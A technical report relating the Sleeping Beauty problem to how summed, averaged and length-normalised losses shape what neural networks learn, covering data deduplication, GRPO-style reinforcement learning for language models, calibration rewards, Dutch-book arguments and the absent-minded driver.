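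In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) observed a similar order in a small experiment with handwritten digits. Two classes had 100 examples each and two had 10. With equal weights, the network separated the two common classes by step 40 and the two rare ones only at about step 183. With larger weights on the rare classes, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. They also proved, for a simplified network with squared loss, that the weights change how fast the network learns each distinction but not the solution it finally reaches.

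A developer can stay in the early stage by stopping when the loss on new episodes begins to rise. Generating fresh episodes throughout is safer, because no case number repeats, so memorising one is useless and the best forecast remains 1/3 or 1/2. Nakkiran and colleagues say that language models are better calibrated than many image classifiers because of early stopping. Developers of language models watch the test loss and stop before it rises, whereas developers of classifiers care about the number of errors and often continue training.

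Case numbers cause a different problem if both awakenings of a Tails episode share the same number. Suppose the program trains the network on Monday's awakening and takes a gradient step before training it on Tuesday's. In a single pass through the data, a number the network has already trained on can only belong to a Tuesday, and so to Tails. A network that could detect this would give Heads a probability of 1/2 for new numbers and 0 for repeated ones, as a Beauty who knew the day would.

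Some evidence suggests that one earlier encounter leaves little for a network to detect. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, tested three methods that use a model's probabilities to detect whether a passage it generated was copied from its training data. For passages that appeared once in the data, all three methods performed close to chance. For passages with many copies, the best method ranked a copied passage above an original one up to 90% of the time. These methods work from outside the model, and a network might make better use of its own parameters. Still, a single repetition in a large dataset probably gives a network little information about which day it is.

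### Repeated documents as repeated awakenings

Language models are often trained on repeated text, because the web is full of copied quotations, licences and advertisements. Kandpal and colleagues counted 400-character passages in two common training sets, OpenWebText and C4, and found millions that occurred ten times or more. A document with ten copies resembles an episode with ten awakenings. Ordinary training adds up the losses from all the copies, so the document should have ten times the influence of one that occurs once.

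The rate at which models reproduce a training passage rises much faster than the number of copies in the training data. Kandpal and colleagues generated large amounts of text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and checked which training passages came out word for word. A passage with ten copies appeared about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. They had expected "calibrated" generation, their term for output in which a passage with twice as many copies appears twice as often. The steeper relation held for every model, passage length and sampling method they tried.

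If Beauty's credence followed the same curve, the derivations would be badly wrong. For example, if a prompt continues with "Heads" in one document and with "Tails" in another that appears ten times, summed loss gives Heads a probability of 1/11, or about 0.09. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 in favor of Tails would give Heads about 0.001.

But much of the gap may arise because Beauty's forecast is a single token, while reproducing a passage requires a model to generate every token correctly, so the probabilities multiply. A passage of 100 characters has roughly 25 tokens, so if each token's probability is about a third higher, on average, the whole passage comes out about 1,000 times as often (1.32^25 ≈ 1,000).

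A model with a steep curve may still be well calibrated. Most passages that occur once in a training set never occur again anywhere, whereas a passage with ten copies is likely to be boilerplate that will also appear in new text. A model that predicts new text well should therefore give a passage that occurs once a much lower probability than its share of the training data. Kandpal and colleagues found that all the models reproduced passages less often than a perfect memoriser would, and the shortfall was greatest for passages with few copies. This is compatible with predicting new text well, though their experiment was not designed to test that.

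Another of their measurements suggests that the models had not reached an optimum for the training data. Doubling the number of training passes roughly tripled the rate of reproduction at every level of duplication. Extra passes don't change each passage's share of the data, so they would make no difference to a model whose outputs had already settled. Before comparing a network's credence with 1/3, researchers should check that further training no longer changes it.

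Developers usually remove many duplicates before training. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found that models trained on uncleaned data are particularly sensitive to repeated examples. Kandpal and colleagues compared two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one trained on C4 and the other on the 2021 paper's deduplicated version of C4. The second model reproduced about one-twentieth as much training text as the first.

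Keeping one of n copies is the same as multiplying each copy's loss by 1/n. *DataFlex* (2026), which describes software for choosing and weighting training data, reports an analysis that treats all data selection as reweighting with weights of 0 and 1. Removing duplicates within each of Beauty's episodes thus gives the network the halfer's credence. Weights between 1/n and 1 give intermediate credences. With a weight of 1/√n, for example, ten copies count as about 3.2, and the credence in "Heads" at the prompt above is 0.24, compared with 0.09 when all copies count fully and 0.50 when only one remains.

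Removing duplicates across a whole dataset is cruder. It can leave just one Heads record and one Tails record, so the network learns 1/2 whatever the coin's bias. A true halfer would answer 0.9 for a coin that lands Heads nine times in ten. With a fair coin, both answers are 1/2, so the developer might notice the error only after changing the coin.

Some newer methods set the weights during training, and those that respond to individual losses can change a credence unintentionally. *DataFlex* mentions one that gives larger weights to examples with higher losses. At a credence of 1/3 in Heads, a Heads awakening has a log loss of 1.10 and a Tails awakening has a log loss of 0.41, so this method would give the Heads awakening more weight. If each weight were proportional to the current loss, summed training would settle at a credence of about 0.43 (original calculation). The method that Li and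 colleagues propose doesn't have this effect, because it sets one weight for each kind of text from that kind's average loss, and all of Beauty's awakenings would get the same weight.

Recent work on repeated data also suggests that the formulas may not hold for small amounts of text. Li and colleagues cite findings that a model may learn little from a type of text until its share of the data passes a threshold, and that the benefit of repetition depends on the scale of training. A few of Beauty's episodes in a large dataset might fall below such a threshold, and the network's answer would then come from other text about coins.

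### An experiment with Beauty's coin

No published experiment appears to have trained a network on Sleeping Beauty episodes with both summed and averaged loss. The closest is a simulation in the online essay *Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty*. Over 100,000 runs, it finds Heads in 0.332 of the awakenings and 0.502 of the runs. The program counts these frequencies but contains no predictor that could learn them. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) offers algorithms and test problems for choosing actions when an agent forgets, but they don't address what credence training produces.

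The missing experiment would take little compute. A program tosses a simulated coin and produces one awakening for Heads and two for Tails, all with the same input. A small network forecasts the result of the toss at each awakening. Three copies start with the same parameters and see the same episodes in the same order, differing only in how the program combines their losses. It sums the first copy's losses over all awakenings, as in *Sleeping Beauty an accuracy based approach*. It averages the second copy's losses within each episode, and the third's over all the awakenings in a batch of two episodes.

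A fair coin alone would be a poor test, because an untrained network often starts with an output near 1/2, so one that had learned nothing would look like a halfer. Varying the coin's bias, the number of awakenings and the input avoids this problem, because each change affects the three predictions differently.

| Setting | Summed | Averaged within episodes | Averaged over batches of two |
|---|---|---|---|
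| Fair coin, 2 awakenings on Tails | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.417 |
| Fair coin, 5 awakenings on Tails | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| Coin with 70% Heads, 2 awakenings on Tails | 0.538 | 0.700 | 0.630 |
| Fair coin, 2 awakenings on Tails, input shows "Monday" | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.588 |

Each network should also be trained from several starting credences, such as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If the final credence depends on the starting one, training has not finished, or something such as clipping is preventing the credence from changing. Both awakenings of an episode must be in the same batch, so that no gradient step separates them. The first runs should use plain gradient steps without regularisation. Li and colleagues point out that multiplying a loss is exactly equivalent to changing its step size only when training uses plain gradient steps, and that many popular training methods rescale updates in more complicated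 ways.

With 10,000 episodes, sampling error would be too small to obscure the differences between the predictions. The fraction of awakenings that follow Heads has a standard error of about 0.004, while the predictions in each row of the table are at least 0.07 apart. The gradient steps add random variation, but smaller steps towards the end of training reduce it.

With a single fixed input, the network has in effect one parameter to learn, so it would be surprising if it missed these values. A more informative version adds a random case number to each awakening. If every number is new, the two main predictions should remain at 1/3 and 1/2. If the program instead trains on the same 100 episodes repeatedly, the network's answers to new numbers should first approach those values and then move away as it memorises the old numbers. If the summed and averaged networks still gave different answers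 after fitting all their training data, that would count against this account.

The hardest version of the experiment would start from a large language model already trained on text about fair coins and probably about Sleeping Beauty. The episodes could use invented words for the two outcomes, so that the model could not repeat an answer from a philosophy text. Once the model is trained on these episodes, the experimenter would measure the probability it gives each word, first at the training input and then at reworded inputs with the same structure. The formulas predict only the answer at the training input. A model that has learned 1/3 there might not give 1/3 in a new story with the same structure, because the loss alone does not determine how the model generalises.

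## Length weighting in reinforcement learning for language models

Developers who train language models to reason must also decide whether a long answer should count for more than a short one. Since 2025, they have debated this in published work and measured the effects of this choice.

In reinforcement learning, these models write a group of answers to the same question, and a checking program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. To calculate an answer's advantage, the training program subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of four answers are right, for example, each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. A gradient step then makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. If all four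 answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

### Three ways to divide the loss

GRPO, a method from DeepSeek, averages the token losses within each answer and then averages across answers. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, instead averages over all the tokens in the group of answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), by Liu, Chen and colleagues, proposes Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which adds up the token losses and divides by a constant, such as the maximum answer length in tokens. Dr. GRPO also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

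If a group has G answers and one of them is L tokens long, each token in that answer has weight 1/(G·L) under GRPO, 1/(total tokens in the group) under DAPO, and 1/(G·M) under Dr. GRPO, where M is the constant. The table shows the weights for one answer of 100 tokens and one of 400, with M set to 1,000.

| Rule | Each token, short answer | Each token, long answer | Whole short answer | Whole long answer | Corresponds to |
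|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.005 | 0.00125 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Episode-averaged loss |
| DAPO | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Batch-averaged loss |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.2 | Summed loss |

Here an answer corresponds to an episode and a group to a batch. Within one group, the token weights in DAPO and Dr. GRPO differ only by a constant factor, but that factor depends on the group's total number of tokens. If the answers to another question have 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, DAPO's weight per token falls to 0.0002, while Dr. GRPO's stays at 0.0005 with the same M.

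Some developers divided the loss by the answer's length without meaning to. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source programs for PPO, an older method whose formula adds up the token losses, and found that all five did this. They suspect programmers carried the habit over from initial training, where the divisor is a constant.

### Longer wrong answers and shorter right ones

Dividing by length makes training favour short answers among the right ones and long answers among the wrong ones, because each token of a longer answer gets a weaker push. In a group of four, with one right and one wrong answer at each of the two lengths, GRPO gives each token of the short right answer an upward push of 0.0025 and each token of the long right answer 0.000625. Tokens in the wrong answers get downward pushes of the same size as those for the right answer of the same length. Under the other two rules,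 every token in the group gets a push of the same size.

A language model controls how long its answers are, whereas Beauty has no control over how many times she wakes. The weighting used in training can therefore change the lengths of the model's answers, which in turn changes their weights.

Liu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on mathematics problems. Answers kept getting longer with GRPO even after the improvement in reward had slowed, but their length levelled off with Dr. GRPO, and wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter. This result suggests that the divisor caused part of the growth in length, which other researchers had often taken as a sign that a model was learning to reason.

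Two other papers give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a simpler training method produced longer answers when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened a model's wrong answers by only 5% on 100 test problems, from an average of 281 tokens to 295, while its right answers stayed at 212.

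A length divisor can also make answers too short. GSPO, a later method, compares the old and new probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens, but its gradient still contains a factor of 1/L. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that GSPO made the answers of a 7-billion-parameter vision model collapse in length, while GRPO made them longer. They attribute the collapse to how GSPO discards updates from whole answers whose probabilities have changed too much. It discards more wrong answers than right ones, so right answers dominate training, and among these the divisor gives more weight to short ones. Their method multiplies each answer's loss by its length, which cancels the 1/L factor.

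The corrected method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Base's average answer length from 2,611 tokens under GSPO to 3,940, and its average score on four mathematics tests from 37.3 to 41.3. It also raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on the 2025 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, from 59.2 to 76.3. The correction also changes the overall size of the updates, so it is unclear how much of these gains comes from the relative weighting.

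Removing the divisor does not always stop answers from growing. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes training a trillion-parameter model whose answers kept getting longer, even on questions it already answered correctly at the first attempt. The paper attributes this growth to a token-level loss giving long answers more credit. But a long answer also contains more tokens whose probabilities have to change, so its larger total weight does not by itself create a preference for length. Some other part of the training may have caused the growth.

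### Which rule trains better models

The first comparison slightly favoured averaging over tokens. *DAPO* adds several changes to GRPO one at a time while training a 32-billion-parameter model. Switching from averaging within each answer to averaging over all tokens raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME problems from 41 to 42. Training also became steadier, which the paper attributes to stronger penalties on long answers full of gibberish and repetition.

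Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, found that the better rule depends on the starting model. They trained two versions of Qwen3-8B and tested them on six mathematics datasets. The base version learned faster and reached a higher peak accuracy when the loss was averaged over tokens. For the version already trained to follow instructions, averaging within answers did better on most of the datasets.

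Two later papers give enough numbers to compare the rules directly. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics and on CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They calculated advantages the same way for every rule, so only the divisor differed. In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared two of the rules on two collections of mathematics problems, DAPO-17k and Polaris. The table gives the best average accuracy during training, in percent.

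| Model and training data | Average within answers | Average over tokens | Constant divisor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, CountDown | 81.1 | 80.0 | 78.1 | He and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-3B, CountDown, longer limit | 87.4 | 84.1 | 81.9 | He and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CountDown | 82.7 | 80.4 | 79.0 | He and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 50.9 | 50.5 | 50.2 | He and colleagues |
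| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 57.3 | 57.8 | 57.6 | He and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 | 36.0 | – | Huang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 | 35.4 | – | Huang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 | 48.8 | – | Huang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 | 48.4 | – | Huang and colleagues |

Averaging within answers works clearly better on CountDown, where many answers ran past the length limit and would otherwise have dominated the updates. On mathematics, most differences are below one percentage point, which could easily arise by chance in a single training run.

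Huang and colleagues conclude that averaging over tokens suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B and that averaging within answers suits Qwen3-1.7B, but their results are more mixed. Averaging over tokens had the higher peak accuracy in three of the four settings but the lower accuracy at the end of training in three of the four. With Qwen3-1.7B on Polaris, for example, averaging over tokens fell from a peak of 48.4% to 43.5% at the end of training, while averaging within answers fell from 48.1% to 46.1%.

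Their explanation for the difference between models is more convincing. Averaging within answers gives each token in a long answer little weight, which matters most when lengths vary widely, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers varied more in length. Averaging over tokens lets the longer group of answers, right or wrong, dominate. This matters most when wrong answers are much longer than right ones, and Qwen3-1.7B had the larger length gap between the two.

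The experiments in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) fit this account. Averaging within answers was unstable for the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, whose answers to the same question varied widely in length, but stable for a model that had already learned to write long reasoning and whose answers varied less in length. The same difference might explain why different rules worked better for the two versions of Qwen3-8B in *Tricks or Traps?*.

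### What the papers mean by bias

These papers also disagree about which rules are biased, partly because they define "biased" differently. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls a rule unbiased if it follows the gradient of the expected reward. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the exact gradient sums the token terms without dividing by length. By this definition, Dr. GRPO is unbiased and GRPO is biased.

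Huang and colleagues use "bias" for an imbalance between right and wrong answers. If the right answer has 100 tokens and the wrong one has 400, averaging over tokens gives a total weight of 0.2 to raising the right answer's probability and 0.8 to lowering the wrong one's. They say Dr. GRPO has the same problem. Their rule averages over tokens separately for right and wrong answers, then weights each average by the number of answers of that kind. It ended training with the highest accuracy in three of their four settings. But the imbalance they remove is part of the exact gradient, so their results are evidence that following the exact gradient is not always best when samples are limited.

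He and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They find that the random variation in an answer's gradient grows roughly in proportion to the answer's length. For answers of 100 and 400 tokens, their formulas imply that the noise, relative to the size of the update, is 25% higher under DAPO and Dr. GRPO than under GRPO. They call GRPO and DAPO biased because both make updates smaller as answers grow, and they propose VL Norm as an unbiased rule with as little noise as possible. It gives each token a weight proportional to L^(−α), rescaled so that the weights of a group's answers have the same sum for every group. The exponent α has the same role as b in the weights n^(−b) for Beauty's episodes.

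VL Norm did better than the other rules in five of six settings, but it is unbiased only if an answer's length is unrelated to its gradient. The proof treats lengths as fixed, so it no longer applies if wrong answers tend to be longer, because length then predicts reward. This is the same problem as informative cluster size in medical trials. With α = 1, VL Norm gives the answers within a group the same relative weights as GRPO, so it has the same bias toward short right answers and long wrong ones.

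Beauty's coin makes the failure easy to see, although VL Norm was not designed for forecasts. With α = 1 and one episode per group, the rescaling cancels the division by length, and the best credence in Heads is 1/3. With two episodes, the expected weights are 7/12 for Heads and 10/12 for Tails, which gives 7/17, or about 0.41. As groups grow, the credence approaches 1/2, whereas under batch-averaged loss it moves away from 1/2. (This calculation is original.)

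### From rewarded answers to stated confidence

None of these experiments measured a credence, because their losses reinforce actions that earn high rewards and do not score forecasts. If a program rewarded Beauty for naming the correct side of the coin and added up the rewards, her probability of answering "Tails" would approach 1, not 2/3. The experiments show that length weights change what a model learns, but they cannot confirm that summed loss leads to a credence of 1/3 in Heads.

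A closer parallel comes from training that rewards a model for stating how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have a model give an answer and then a confidence q between 0 and 1. With r equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

r − (q − r)².

The second term is the Brier penalty. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model also maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

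The logarithmic score would not work here, even though it is strictly proper. At p = 1/2, the expected reward would be 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193, but a model could get 0 by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper score avoids this problem if the reward for a right answer is large enough.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs. Ordinary right-or-wrong rewards gave 63.0% accuracy and an expected calibration error of 0.37. Adding the Brier term reduced the calibration error to 0.03, with 62.1% accuracy. On mathematics, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

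Most of the improvement seems to come from the reward itself. Asking the ordinarily trained model to write about its uncertainty before stating a confidence only reduced its error from 0.37 to 0.34. With the new reward, the model's error was 0.09 even when it skipped that step. On six unfamiliar tests, the new reward gave an average error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for ordinary rewards, but the model was still far from calibrated.

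### When length weights distort the confidence

The training program multiplies the reward signal for a stated confidence by the same weight w as for every other token in the answer. If we ignore clipping and the division by the standard deviation, subtracting the group's average reward does not change which confidence training favours. Given the text that the model has seen when it states its confidence, the best value is

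q = E[w·r] / E[w].

This formula extends the earlier one to any input, replacing Heads with r. The weights therefore matter only if they carry information about r that the preceding text does not.

Damani and colleagues put the confidence at the end of the response, after the reasoning, the answer and the discussion of uncertainty. By then the model's context contains nearly everything that determines the response's length, so even GRPO's weights would cancel for a sufficiently flexible model. They instead divide the loss by the number of tokens in the local batch, which also depends on the other responses. This should also make little difference, because once the question is known, the lengths of the other responses carry no further information about whether this one is right. They also leave out the division by the standard deviation, which would add another weight that depends on the rewards.

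The result would be different if the model stated its confidence before reasoning. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question have 100 tokens and half have 400, and 80% of the short ones and 20% of the long ones are right. Before the reasoning starts, the answer could turn out to be either length, so its chance of being right is 1/2. The table gives the confidence each rule favours, assuming the stated number does not affect the reasoning that follows. The calculation is original to this report.

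| When the model states its confidence | GRPO | DAPO, groups of two | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a short answer | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After a long answer | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Before reasoning | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

GRPO gives each token in a short answer four times the weight of a token in a long one, so the confidence in the last row is (4 × 0.8 + 0.2)/5 = 0.68. The model would be overconfident even though the Brier score is strictly proper. DAPO's distortion shrinks as the groups get larger. With 32 answers per group, the confidence would be about 0.51.

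Even if the model states its confidence after the answer, it might state the same confidence for long and short answers until it learns that its long answers are less reliable. GRPO would then push that confidence towards 0.68 again. The error should disappear as the model learns the difference.

Text that follows a model's stated confidence can distort that confidence in a way that more training does not correct. A coding model might write a program, state its confidence that the program works, and then run some tests. If the program passes, the episode ends at 100 tokens. If it fails, the model writes another 300 tokens of repairs. When half of the programs pass, training with GRPO pushes the stated confidence in the first attempt to 0.8, because failures lead to longer episodes, which get less weight per token. Dividing by a constant instead of the episode's length gives the correct 0.5,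 and so would ending the scored text at the stated confidence.

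## Bets, policies and stated answers as evidence of a credence

A network that has learned from rewards may never state a probability, so we have to infer its credence from what it does. Bets are the traditional evidence of a person's credence. Someone who will pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if a coin lands Heads presumably gives Heads a credence of 1/2. Beauty's bets are harder to interpret because she faces the same bet once if the coin lands Heads and twice if it lands Tails, and she cannot remember any earlier bet.

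### A bet at every awakening

Conitzer's lecture slides, *Sleeping Beauty and games of imperfect recall*, describe a bet that researchers offer Beauty every time she wakes. She wins 11 if the coin landed Heads and loses 10 if it landed Tails. Whether she accepts depends on her decision theory as well as her credence. A causal decision theorist counts only the present bet. An evidential decision theorist takes accepting now as a sign that she also accepts on the other day, so she expects to lose 20 in total if the coin landed Tails.

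A halfer who reasons causally expects to gain 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 10 = 0.5, so she accepts. She is then sure to lose money if she has also made a bet on Sunday that loses 12 on Heads and wins 13 on Tails, which anyone who thinks the coin is fair should accept. If the coin lands Heads, she loses 12 and wins 11, for a net loss of 1. If it lands Tails, she wins 13 and loses 10 twice, for a net loss of 7. Philosophers call a set of bets a Dutch book if the bettor finds each one acceptable but together they guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock published this argument against halfers in 2004.

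An evidential thirder turns down the bet on Heads, but she overrates Tails because she counts the extra awakening twice, once in her credence and again when she adds up both bets. Suppose the researchers instead offer a bet that costs her 15 on Heads and pays her 5 at each of the two Tails awakenings. She expects to gain (2/3) × 10 − (1/3) × 15 = 1.67, so she accepts. If she also made a bet on Sunday that pays 12 on Heads and costs 11 on Tails, she loses 3 overall on Heads and 1 on Tails.

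The table gives the expected gain from a bet that pays h on Heads and t at each Tails awakening. A negative payment is a loss. The stakes for the bet on Tails are original to this report.

| Reasoner | Expected gain | Bet on Heads (h = 11, t = −10) | Bet on Tails (h = −15, t = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal thirder | (h + 2t)/3 | −3.00 | −1.67 |
| Evidential halfer | (h + 2t)/2 | −4.50 | −2.50 |
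| Causal halfer | (h + t)/2 | 0.50 | −5.00 |
| Evidential thirder | (h + 4t)/3 | −9.67 | 1.67 |

The causal thirder and the evidential halfer make the same choice for every h and t, because their expected gains always have the same sign. This is also the choice Beauty would have wanted on Sunday, when the expected total is (h + 2t)/2. In *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, Briggs (2009) uses Dutch books and scoring rules to argue for these two pairings of credence and decision theory.

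Irrelevant details in the input do not help tell the two apart. In Dorr's version with a skylight, a double halfer's credence in Heads falls towards 1/3 as the number of possible kinds of weather grows. But if she treats her choice as evidence only about awakenings with the same weather, she also has fewer extra bets to account for, and the two effects cancel exactly. Briggs still counts this sensitivity to irrelevant information as a reason to prefer thirding, and with it causal decision theory.

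Kai Draper and Joel Pust showed in 2008 that a Lewisian halfer can be led into a sure loss whichever theory of choice she follows. Suppose she again makes the Sunday bet that costs 12 on Heads and pays 13 on Tails. On Monday the researchers tell her the day and offer a bet that pays 11 on Heads and costs 15 on Tails. Her credence in Heads is now 2/3, so she expects to gain 2.33 and accepts. Between the two bets, she loses 1 on Heads and 2 on Tails. Evidential reasoning does not protect her, because she makes the Monday bet only once however the coin lands. A network trained on full-episode averages would have the same credence of 2/3 when its input showed "Monday".

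Other halfers can reply by rejecting causal decision theory. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends 1/2 by arguing that the theory is unsuitable for the problem. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* argues that a halfer's vulnerability to a Dutch book does not show that she is irrational, and points out that Joseph Halpern constructed a Dutch book against thirders.

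### Payoffs as a guide to belief

Conitzer proved that a thirder who reasons causally always does best in additive problems, where payoffs add up and no choice affects later awakenings. No Dutch book therefore works against her if she knows in advance which bets she will face, her choices do not affect later awakenings or other bets, and she faces the same bet at awakenings she cannot tell apart. Halpern's Dutch book must break one of these conditions or assume a thirder who does not reason causally.

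The causal halfer and the evidential thirder can both fail to choose the option with the highest average total, even when nobody is trying to exploit them. Suppose Beauty presses Left or Right at each awakening. Left pays 3 on Heads, and Right pays 2 at each Tails awakening. Always pressing Right earns 2 on average and always pressing Left earns 1.5, but a causal halfer compares 1.5 for Left with 1 for Right and presses Left. If Left pays 5 instead, always pressing Left is better, averaging 2.5. But an evidential thirder compares 5/3 for Left with 8/3 for Right and presses Right.

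The evidential halfer no longer bets well when her choice in one situation is evidence about her choice in a similar one. Conitzer's example uses a three-sided coin that lands Heads, Tails or Edge with equal probability. On Heads, Beauty wakes once in, say, a blue room. On Tails, she wakes once in a red room, and on Edge, she wakes once in each. Pressing Left pays 3 on Heads or Tails, and pressing Right pays 2 at each awakening on Edge. Always pressing Left earns 2 on average, compared with 4/3 for always pressing Right.

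In the blue room, halfers and thirders agree that Heads and Edge each have probability 1/2. A causal reasoner expects 1.5 from Left and 1 from Right, so she presses Left. An evidential reasoner reasons that the red room poses the same problem, so if she presses Right in one room, she probably presses Right in the other. She therefore expects (1/2) × 4 = 2 from Right and presses it. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2015) uses the same idea to construct bets that guarantee a loss for both evidential halfers and evidential thirders. An evidential halfer could deny that her choice in one room is evidence about her choice in the other, but that would be harder to maintain for a network, since the same parameters produce its choices in both rooms.

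Outside additive problems, an agent can get a high payoff while holding a false belief. In Conitzer's Three Awakenings game, Beauty wakes three times and there is no coin. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. A causal reasoner who assumes that her other two choices match each other gets $100 more by pressing Right than Left, whether those choices are both Left or both Right. She therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, instead of the $200 she would get by never pressing it.

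Conitzer then adds a coin that lands Heads 99% of the time. Heads leads to the same game, while Tails pays $100 for each press of Left. A causal Beauty with the correct credence still presses Right and earns $99 on average. If she wrongly believes that Tails has a 99% chance, she presses Left and earns 0.99 × 200 + 0.01 × 300 = $201. A developer who kept the higher-earning agent would keep the one with the false belief.

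### The absent-minded driver

Reinforcement learning produces a policy, which gives the probability of each action for each input. The standard example of a forgetful agent choosing a policy is the absent-minded driver, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A driver's route has two identical exits, and at either one she cannot remember whether she has already passed the other. In one version, she gets 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second and 1 for missing both.

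If she continues with probability c at each exit, her expected payoff is

4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c²,

which is highest at c = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1, so she does best to randomise. Tewolde and colleagues point out that a lone player who remembers everything never has a strict reason to do so.

A causal thirder who follows this policy has no reason to change her mind at an exit. She always reaches the first exit and reaches the second on 2/3 of her trips, so her credences that she is at the first and second exits are 3/5 and 2/5. Exiting now is worth (2/5) × 4 = 1.6. If she continues from the first exit, she can expect (1/3) × 4 + (2/3) × 1 = 2, and if she continues from the second, she gets 1. Continuing is also worth (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 1.6.

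An evidential double halfer also chooses to continue with probability 2/3. Every trip reaches at least one exit, so reaching one does not change the probability she gives to each complete route, and her expected payoff is again 4c − 3c². Her credence that she is at the first exit is 2/3 rather than 3/5, but nobody could tell this from her driving. The table, an original calculation, adds the other two reasoners.

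| Reasoner | Chance of continuing | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Causal thirder | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| Evidential double halfer | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| Causal halfer | 0.743 | 1.316 |
| Evidential thirder | 0.528 | 1.275 |

### Where gradient training stops

A program that trains the driver by gradient steps changes c in proportion to the slope of the expected payoff, 4 − 6c. This slope equals the advantage the causal thirder sees in continuing, multiplied by the average number of exits she reaches per trip. At c = 1/2, for example, she has a credence of 2/3 in being at the first exit. Continuing is worth (2/3) × 2.5 + (1/3) × 1 = 2 and exiting is worth (1/3) × 4 = 4/3, so continuing is better by 2/3. She reaches 1.5 exits per trip on average, and multiplying this by the advantage of 2/3 gives 1, the slope at c = 1/2.

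Tewolde and colleagues prove that this holds for every problem with a single forgetful player. The slope for an action equals the causal thirder's expected payoff from taking it once, multiplied by the expected number of visits to that decision point. At a first-order optimum, the payoff does not slope upward in any direction that keeps the probabilities valid. A policy is an equilibrium for a causal thirder if she would not depart from it at any decision point she reaches, assuming that she follows it everywhere else. They prove that the first-order optima are exactly these equilibria, so gradient training settles only at one of them.

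The theorem concerns the slope of the reward and requires no assumption about what the network believes, so it does not show that the trained network is a causal thirder. The best policy is always an equilibrium for an evidential double halfer, and every such equilibrium is also one for a causal thirder. A network that has found the best policy therefore fits both descriptions.

A causal thirder never prefers to deviate from the best policy for an agent without memory. If she preferred some other action, shifting a little probability towards it would raise the expected payoff, so the policy could not have been the best. But she may also prefer not to deviate from a poor policy. Suppose the driver's payoffs are changed to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for missing both. A causal thirder whose policy is always to exit knows that she is at the first exit. If she continued just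 this once, her policy would make her take the second exit and get 0, so she exits and gets 1. Some critics find this clearly unreasonable, since always continuing earns 2.

Gradient training can produce the same mistake. The expected payoff is now 1 − c + 2c², and its slope is 4c − 1. A network that starts with c below 1/4 therefore drifts toward always exiting, and one that starts above 1/4 drifts toward always continuing. An evidential double halfer would always continue, so the network that exits looks like a causal reasoner, which could be either a halfer or a thirder. But the two networks differ only in their starting value of c, so their behavior can be explained without any difference in belief.

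Poor equilibria are hard to rule out because finding the best policy is hard. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the problem of deciding whether any policy reaches a given payoff as NP-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient method for all large cases. The paper also lists efficient methods for finding a causal thirder's equilibrium to moderate accuracy, and for finding an evidential double halfer's if the number of actions at each decision point is fixed.

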